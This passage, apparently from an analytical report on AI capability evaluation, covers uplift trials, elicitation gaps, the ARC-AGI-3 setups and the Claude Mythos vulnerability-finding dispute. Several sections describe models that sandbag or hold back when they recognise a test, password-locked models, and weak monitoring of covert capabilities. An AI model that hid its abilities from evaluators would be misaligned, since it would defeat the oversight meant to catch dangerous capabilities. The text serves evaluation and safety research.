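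Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the four extra hours of work. A group that returned with only the search engine would have separated the effect of the model from that of the extra time. The comparison of new plans does not have this problem, because both groups had six hours.

The study also shows why expert-level output is not enough to establish uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift only for the radiological plans. High-quality advice adds little if people can put together a similar plan with a search engine.

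For the radiological finding, the search engine is a weak baseline. A critic could challenge the finding by showing that people with an open-weight model write equally good plans. For the other three fields, a search engine is a cautious baseline, but the strict test is less cautious. It makes a false alarm unlikely but is more likely to miss smaller effects, so it suits a rule-in claim better than a rule-out claim. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters before release, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

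The table lists the main trials that compared people with and without a model.

| Trial | Participants | Type of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Written plans | 2.53 times for Opus 4, 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 |
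| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | About 17% with models, 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Written plans | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

### Keeping AI out of the control group

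All these comparisons become harder to run as AI spreads into ordinary software. Google now shows AI-written summaries above its search results, so a control group told to "just use the internet" will soon be using AI. Active Site blocked the summaries and all known AI tools on participants' devices and on its network. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a version of Google's results without the summaries. The researchers could see any use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. They thought cheating unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good scores.

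AI use in the control group makes uplift look smaller than it is. If a share c of that group uses AI as effectively as the model group does, the expected difference shrinks to

(1 − c) × (p₂ − p₁).

In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group, about 5%, admitted to occasional AI use. Even if those four had gained the full benefit of AI, the difference between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5%, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

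Heavier use of models by the control group would be a serious problem. Suppose models raise the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, but half the control group uses them too. The control group's rate then rises to 13.3%, and researchers need about 380 people in each group instead of 76 to detect the remaining difference. A developer could then report "no significant uplift" for a model that triples people's chances of success.

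Strict blocking prevents this but creates a control group unlike most people outside the trial. The trial then measures how much AI adds to a world without AI, which is roughly what OpenAI's threshold requires with its 2021 baseline. It doesn't measure what a new model adds for someone who already has AI in a search engine and an open-weight model on a laptop. Leaving AI search summaries on comes closer to that person's situation, but unless the researchers record how much AI the control group used, readers can't tell which baseline the trial measured.

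One way around the problem is to give everyone a model and vary which one they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design for AI research. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

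Expressing uplift as time saved also avoids Active Site's problem with a task almost nobody finished, because every participant who makes progress adds information. The pilot covered a single task and did not involve biology, but biosecurity researchers could use the same design with an open-weight model as the baseline. They would need to use the same baseline in every trial. If each new model is compared only with its predecessor, every trial could find a modest uplift while the total gain from AI keeps growing.

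## Measuring the model at full strength

In every trial that gave people a model, the result depended partly on how well they used it. This matters little for a rule-in claim, since better use would only have raised the score, but it can invalidate a rule-out claim, because a test covers only the ways of using the model that someone tried.

Apart from luck, each new technique evaluators try either raises their measured score, s, or leaves it unchanged, so s approaches S, the best score anyone could get, from below. But the evaluators cannot tell how far s is below S. Google's researchers had the same problem in 2019, when they searched for a good order in which to contract their tensor networks and missed orders much better than the ones they found.

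### Prompts, attempts and tools

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped older models a great deal, and it was one of the basic techniques Anthropic admitted leaving out of some tests in 2024. Recent models already reason before they answer. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction raised such models' accuracy by a few per cent at most.

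The settings used with the prompt can matter much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and it gives higher scores to models that finish in few moves compared with human players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports results for six reasoning settings. On the benchmark's standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% on "low" and 62.7% on "max". It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score on "low", so evaluators have to test the settings rather than guess which is best.

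Repeated attempts help whenever someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4, fixed 72.7% of the problems in a software benchmark with one attempt at each. The figure rose to 80.2% when the company ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. The gain would be smaller in a laboratory, where checking one answer can take weeks.

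The same formula shows how little a run of failures proves. If a model fails ten times out of ten, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 26%. At a rate of 26%, the next ten attempts would include a success 95% of the time. Suppose the evaluator instead wants to be 95% confident that someone making k attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. The number of failures needed, with no successes, is

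n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58k.

Ruling out success for someone who will try 100 times would therefore take about 5,800 failed attempts. Evaluators rarely run that many on a long task, so they also look at how far the failed attempts got.

Tools let a model do things that it can't do, or can't do reliably, on its own. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model scored 88.9% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 98.4% when it could run Python code. Newer models also write their own tools. In a more advanced setup that let Astra run code, ARC Prize watched the model play a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what had happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players in its tests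 had no code interpreter.

### One benchmark, two setups

Scaffolding has produced the most striking recent gains, and ARC-AGI-3 is useful for measuring them because the same model has played the same kind of game under two setups. OpenAI began investigating when its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the software that connected the model to the games.

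The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning from move to move and had the model summarise a long history instead of dropping the beginning. With these changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

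OpenAI also estimated from game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. A reader would have concluded from the standard setup that GPT-5.6 Sol was far below an ordinary person at these games, but it came fairly close with the other setup.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways itself, on private games. ARC Prize calls the second setup a "provider adapter" because it uses the memory features the developer designed for the model.

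| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Once the model could keep its reasoning, the setting that had made a 45-point difference hardly mattered. The better setup also cost less, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the games at "max". Stronger elicitation therefore does not always cost more, although evaluators sometimes assume it does.

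The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted, and 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes it as the first model to reach a perfect score. On the standard setup, it scored about 8 points higher than its predecessor, a smaller gain than the 37 points the predecessor had gained from the change of setup alone.

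ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping its standard setup. Giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. It now reports scores from both the standard and adapted setups. A safety evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs the adapted score, because people who misuse a model will use whatever software gets the most from it. Even that score comes from only one good setup, and it can't show how the model would perform with a better setup on a harder benchmark where it still has room to improve.

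### Further training

Training a model on a task can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

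Much of the 37.6-point gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. Only 8.6 points remained after the researchers accounted for this. An evaluator who tested the original model and reported 36% would have been measuring its formatting as well as its mathematics. A dangerous-capability test with an automatic grader can have the same problem, and reading a sample of the failed answers is an easy way to catch it.

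### What people fail to get from a model

People working with a model often do worse than the model can do alone. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did much better on biology problems with models than without, but the models alone often scored higher still. The researchers gave the models most of the questions with one prompt and no worked examples, so even those scores may not be the models' best.

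Participants could have copied the model's answers to written questions, so the model's own score is a rough lower limit on what a novice and the model could have achieved together. Pairs that scored lower did not make full use of the model. Some novices may have overruled correct advice, or chosen the wrong answer when several models disagreed. Only 11% of participants used the best model, Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

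People working in a laboratory can also leave some of a model's abilities unused. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. All the models could interpret photographs, and a picture of a failed experiment may contain details that a beginner wouldn't know to describe. This doesn't show how many more people would have succeeded if they had uploaded photographs, because those who did may have differed in other ways.

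Whether such a trial should train its participants to use AI depends on the claim it is meant to support. Untrained novices are the right people for estimating what a typical beginner would achieve now. They are a poor choice for a rule-out claim, because some of the people the claim covers will be skilled users, and the others will learn. A developer could reduce this problem by giving participants practice beforehand, or by adding a group in which each novice works with an experienced user of the model.

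### How far published tests trail the best systems

Readers who rely on academic papers face a further gap, because many of the papers test models that were already behind the frontier when tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap in papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They searched a research database for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept the 18,574 of 112,303 results that evaluated a model.

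The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, the gap was the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test minus the score of the tested model. The median was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested and best available models was also growing by about 4 points a year.

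That median depends heavily on estimated dates. Only 18.4% of the papers audited in full text reported when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline 10.45. The estimated dates may be too late, or researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a recent model. Either way, the typical paper tested a model behind the best, but 10.45 relies on estimates and shouldn't be quoted as a direct measurement.

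The papers also left out much of what a reader needs to judge the setup. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet the audit estimates that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper that tests one cheap model without tools and concludes that AI cannot do a task is making a rule-out claim, even if its author did not think of it as one.

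Small shortfalls in a setup could compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine independent features of a setup each preserve 95% of a model's performance, only 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% does. They acknowledge that the features interact in practice. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, keeping the model's reasoning made up for a low reasoning setting. They didn't rerun any of the old tests with newer models, so the audit measures how far the tested models trailed but can't show how many of the conclusions were wrong.

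### Estimating the remaining gap

Evaluators can reduce the gap by running experiments on elicitation itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in 2025. Such experiments need one set of tasks for developing a setup and another for scoring it. If someone tries 50 equally good prompts on the same 20 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest prompt will score about 75%. That looks like a gain of 25 points from better prompting, but the gain would disappear on new tasks. This error makes the model look stronger than it is, so it undermines rule-in claims more than rule-out claims.

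A harder problem is that nobody knows S, the model's true best score, so nobody can say what share of it a method recovers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got round this by building models whose best score they did know. They trained each model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. With the password they could measure the full ability, and without it they could see how much of that ability a method brought back. If w is the score of the locked model, the share recovered is

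(s − w) / (S − w).

If a locked model scores 20% without its password and 70% with it, a method that raises its score to 60% without the password has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few high-quality examples often recovered all of it. When they had no examples and could only grade the model's attempts, training still often worked, but less reliably. This is a serious limitation because there may be nobody who can write examples for abilities beyond those of human experts.

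Later studies made the hidden abilities harder to find. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) could recover them by prompting alone when the task was answering multiple-choice questions. When the task was writing code and they had hidden the ability with a more robust method, only further training recovered it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, from the UK institute and its partners, had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests (known as sandbagging). A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the others too, so it was better for measuring ability than for detecting sandbagging.

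These results support using further training to check any claim that a model lacks a capability, if that claim rests on prompting alone. They don't show how far prompting understates an ordinary model's abilities. Researchers had put the locked abilities in the test models and knew what to look for, whereas the abilities that evaluators miss in practice may need a tool or a division of labour that nobody has built yet.

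In 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to measure directly how capable they could become. Anyone could train the models further once the weights were public, so the company would have learned little about the worst case by testing them as released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's own researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then ran the company's risk evaluations on the result. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields.

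The researchers also compared the trained model with open-weight models that other companies had already released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them nearly matched it. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. Only gpt-oss had received the extra training. In the earlier notation, OpenAI had worked hard to reduce S − s but had not tried to reduce B − b. This would tend to exaggerate what its own model added, which is the safer direction of error for a rule-out claim.

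The study is one of the better rule-out arguments available because a well-equipped company tried hard to produce the dangerous version and published the result. Its conclusion is still limited in time, since the researchers used the training methods and tools of 2025 and people with better ones will still have access to the weights.

### When to stop

A critic can respond to any claim that a model lacks a capability by saying the evaluators stopped too soon, because there is always another prompt to try or another tool to build. Strictly speaking, the objection is correct, since no finite series of tests can cover every use of a model. A claim that required such coverage would be impossible to establish.

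But a developer only needs to know what the people covered by the threshold could do with the model before the next assessment, not what someone with unlimited time and skill could do. That suggests a stopping rule based on effort, in which evaluators estimate how much money, time and expertise those people could bring and stop testing only after using more. The rule at least gives critics a number to dispute, although a single evaluator may still miss an idea that one of many thousands of users will have.

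Evaluators could instead stop when further work brings little improvement, but this rule should require that several different approaches have levelled off, because diminishing returns from one kind of effort are no evidence about the others. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, raising Astra's reasoning from "medium" to "high" added 16 points to its score, the next step added 4.5, and the last added 3.4. An evaluator could reasonably have expected the model to level off below 70%, but with a different setup it scored nearly 100%.

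Evaluators can also leave a safety margin. If T is the threshold, g is an allowance for the elicitation gap and d is an allowance for improvements before the next test, they should rule the capability out only if

s + g + d < T.

The result then depends on g. Past surprises help in estimating it, but the estimate can still be far too low. OpenAI's two changes had added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. An evaluator who used 25 points as the allowance for GPT-6 Astra would have predicted a best score of about 88%, which was 12 points too low.

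Some recent rule-out claims have had no margin. One is Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

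METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, even if those models had crossed the threshold. A model can cross the threshold and pose little catastrophic risk because the threshold is an early warning, set below the level at which METR would expect catastrophe. The margin between the two means that a mistake about the threshold need not be disastrous, but outsiders can't check how large that margin is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

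The third reply is to test again. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated, even if the company had not built a more powerful model. Retesting an old model with a new setup also shows most directly how large the gap used to be, much as the classical runs of 2021 showed how far off Google's 2019 estimate had been. Retesting works best for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the new result is worse. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow in advance for all the elicitation that will follow.

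### When the argument rests on weak models

The risk from a model that might act against its developers' intentions is especially hard to rule out by testing, because the model itself may affect the result. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low for its models as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

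They were much less impressed by the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A favourable test result is weak evidence if the test would probably have given the same result when the risk was higher.

The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Even a well-designed evaluation could underestimate them if the model recognises the test and holds back. The report also lists the possibility that models notice evaluations more often than Anthropic thinks. Better tools and more attempts wouldn't correct for a model holding back. Further training might, judging by the sandbagging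 contest, but human researchers had taught the models in that contest to hold back, and a model that came to do so by itself might behave differently.

METR's agreement was not an independent measurement either, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

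METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research, which made an argument of this kind, did not adequately support its conclusion. An argument from limited capability also weakens each time the models improve. The August report covered the models of July, and Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. METR's reason for agreeing in October applies to these newer models only if someone has measured their covert abilities too.

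## Testing a rebuttal: Claude Mythos and the small open models

In April 2026, a dispute about AI and computer security followed much the same course as the 2019 quantum one. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking to release to the public. Within two days, the security company AISLE challenged the baseline, as IBM had done, by replying that small, cheap models could spot the same bugs.

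### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is something that uses it, such as a program or a specially prepared input. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that, when a user told it to, the model could find unknown vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser" and build exploits for them. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for a serious flaw in the evening and found a working exploit the next morning.

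Anthropic's baseline for exploits was its own previous models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure they could cause at each, on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets.

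To test how well Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities, the team had it look for unknown bugs in real software, because it had nearly reached the top of the existing benchmarks. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a bug. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the most likely, and could run the program to test suspected bugs. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

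One such search found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an outsider crash a machine. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. They don't report what an older model would have found in OpenBSD with the same setup and budget.

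Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the details because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. It published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that it had them in April. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Critics had only a handful of described bugs to work with, whereas Google had released its circuits and samples for anyone to test.

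Anthropic gave the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. That reasoning assumes attackers could not already get similar help elsewhere.

### AISLE's reply

Stanislav Fort tested that assumption in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on two of the bugs Anthropic had described. Fort founded AISLE, which builds an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He started with Anthropic's showcase, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system that could give an outsider complete control of a server. He isolated the faulty function, added context about what it does, and gave it to eight cheaper models, all of which found the bug. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments).

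The OpenBSD bug was much harder. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning Anthropic had published, and Fort gave it an A+. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, recovered part of the chain and got an A−. The other six got grades from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD bug perfectly but called the OpenBSD code "robust".

Fort wrote that his tests were "not end-to-end autonomous repo-scale discovery tests." The models received the right function, often with a hint about what to consider, so he called their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But they had no tools and could not run code, which probably held them back.

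Giving the small models the function removes most of the work, because the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 35,000 source files to search. Pan and Zhang's first classical simulation of Sycamore had a similar weakness, since the strings it produced were correlated. Both challengers did something impressive, but on an easier version of the task.

### False alarms on repaired code

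After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran six models three times on each version of the function. All six found the bug in every run on the unpatched code, but they also raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the patched code.

Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run, and three of the models were wrong in every run on the repaired code. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored eight out of eight on Fort's original FreeBSD test. Fort had included one exercise with safe code, a short piece of a web application that looks dangerous. gpt-oss-120b wrongly reported a vulnerability on that exercise, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b answered correctly.

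False alarms matter so much because faulty functions are rare. Suppose that one function in 10,000 is faulty, and that a model always catches it but also raises an alarm on 67% of sound functions, the rate in Fort's test. A scan of 10,000 functions then produces one true report and

9,999 × 0.67 ≈ 6,700

false ones. At ten minutes a report, a reviewer would need over 1,100 hours to get through them. For even half the reports to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

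Repeated checks can lower the false-alarm rate, but only if they make different mistakes. Starting from a rate of 67%, it would take 23 independent checks in a row to reach one in 10,000. Three of Fort's models made the same mistake in all three runs, so running them again would have done little to lower the rate.

A real scan would have a better ratio than 6,700 to one, because repaired code is an unusually hard test. The repaired function is almost identical to one that was dangerous, and it still handles untrusted data from a network. Most functions give a model much less reason for suspicion. Fort also thinks his prompt nudged the models towards finding something. The 67% is an average over very different models, and anyone building a scanner would choose the best of them. But three correct answers from gpt-oss-120b on one function are weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms,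 since a model with a false-alarm rate of 63% would get three in a row right 5% of the time.

The reports burden the people who receive them. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* describes the maintainers of widely used open-source projects as "drowning in reports" and calls their attention the most expensive resource in the enterprise. Its auditors therefore send only bugs they believe are high or critical severity.

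### Finding the right function

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed Fort's main simplification. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each bug and asked them to find the vulnerability. The models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) each had eight attempts per bug.

The models reported the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 attempts for OpenBSD and two of 40 for FreeBSD. Some models came closer. Opus 4.6, for example, mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after naming a different problem.

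Semgrep then gave the models the individual functions, as Fort had. The three leading commercial models flagged the FreeBSD bug in all 24 attempts. On the OpenBSD function, only four of 40 answers contained all three parts of the explanation, and at least one of those still concluded that the code was safe.

These results show that older models were unreliable at search, but not that they were incapable of it. Eight straight failures can't rule out a success rate of 31%, and Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Semgrep notes that running a cheap model ten times makes sense if it costs a tenth as much. Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview on the same files, so nobody knows how often that model would have succeeded in eight attempts.

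Fort's reply, *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that feeds every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for bugs in it, and then reviews each suspected bug sceptically over several rounds. Given the whole file with the FreeBSD bug, six models caught it in 13 of 18 runs, and they wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. Semgrep had also supplied the whole file, so much of the improvement probably came from the scaffolding. But AISLE knew which bug it was looking for and had tuned its prompts to that class of bug. The one-in-18 figure also counts only false alarms about that particular bug, not those about the rest of the file.

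AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. The automatic review left hundreds of suspected bugs, perhaps one for every hundred files, which is far fewer than a 67% false-alarm rate would produce. Fort ranked them by the system's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, and FreeBSD's developers have confirmed some of them. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100.

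This is much better evidence than the results on isolated functions, because the cheap models found new bugs without being told where to look. But it does not repeat Anthropic's result. Fort does not report whether the showcase bug would have ranked among the 30 or 40 that somebody examined, and his tests of the scanner on known bugs left out the harder one in OpenBSD.

An outsider's attempt suggests how much the ranking matters. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with open-weight models on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contains the showcase bug. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the scanner's own review. After checking all 30 against the source code, clearbluejar found one real defect, which was not the showcase bug.

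The model missed the bug partly by chance. When clearbluejar ran it on the faulty file 17 more times, it caught the bug every time. The false alarms were a more persistent problem. In an extra step, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five and kept the showcase bug in all five trials. Because clearbluejar designed the step after reading the 30 findings, it may work less well on unfamiliar code, though it also cut a second model's findings from 21 to four.

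AISLE was therefore right that the system around a model matters a great deal, and it built a stronger baseline than Anthropic had reported. But that baseline includes people who know how to build such a system and sort through its output, and Anthropic's claim was partly about people without those skills. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted a person who said that Mythos could find more "with a weaker prompt" than earlier models, which had needed longer and more detailed instructions. This may be the most important difference for a novice.

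### From a bug to a working exploit

AISLE's evidence was weakest on exploits. Fort asked the models he tested to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD bug, and many of the answers were plausible. None described the method Mythos Preview had used, and AISLE neither built nor ran an exploit. Fort himself concluded that a model like Mythos "genuinely separates" from the rest in this kind of inventive engineering, although he expected the gap to narrow if the cheaper models had tools.

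Independent tests supported Anthropic here. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

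Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-building. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The review explained that some people had found the two models about equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners.

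Epoch AI could not say how much Claude Mythos had advanced the discovery of vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much funding. In uplift-trial terms, there was no control group with the same budget.

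The closest thing to a test against a strengthened baseline was the search of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that several AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had. A result from one project isn't conclusive, especially when the project has so few easy bugs left, but it counts against the idea that only Mythos could find what remained.

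Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That advantage comes partly from its skill with exploits. A model that can make a program fail on demand can discard any bug report it can't confirm that way, so no person has to read it. Carlini and colleagues relied on an automatic tool that detects improper uses of memory, which had not yet given them a false alarm. As Semgrep points out, this filtering also discards real bugs that the model couldn't exploit. Still, search and exploitation are not separate abilities, and AISLE's case is weaker because it tested only one of them.

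### Grading the rebuttal

LaRose's three grades were made for quantum claims, but they fit this dispute reasonably well if each part of the work gets its own grade.

| Part of the work | What the cheaper models did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the FreeBSD bug in an isolated function | All eight found it | Strong refutation |
| Recognise the OpenBSD bug in an isolated function | One of eight gave the full explanation, after a hint | Weak refutation |
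| Search for the FreeBSD bug | 13 of 18 runs on the right file, and new bugs from a full scan | Weak refutation |
| Search for the OpenBSD bug | One of 40 attempts on the whole file named the right function first | None |
| Build a working exploit | Written plans only | None |

The strong refutation in the top row rests mainly on gpt-oss-120b, the only model that also recognised the repaired code every time. It also refutes a claim Anthropic had not made, since Mythos Preview had searched whole projects. AISLE seriously weakened a looser idea, common in the discussion that followed, that AI could not find such bugs before Mythos. The dispute did not affect Anthropic's claim that the model could build exploits, which was the part that best supported restricting it.

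All the companies in the dispute had something to sell. Anthropic sells access to its models, and calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. AISLE concluded that the system matters more than the model, and it sells such a system, which by June it was promoting as "Mythos" at home. Fort has since cited a University of California, Berkeley tracker on which AISLE outranks Anthropic in four of eight categories. Semgrep recommended narrowing the search with conventional tools before using a language model, and called this result "not unwelcome". The clearbluejar test's author teaches a course on building such systems.

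These interests make some results more informative than others, though they don't make the results wrong. AISLE had no commercial reason to publish the 12 false alarms, so that figure is more credible than its estimates of how much cheaper its approach is. AISI is a government body with no competing product.

### What cheaper models could do by December 2026

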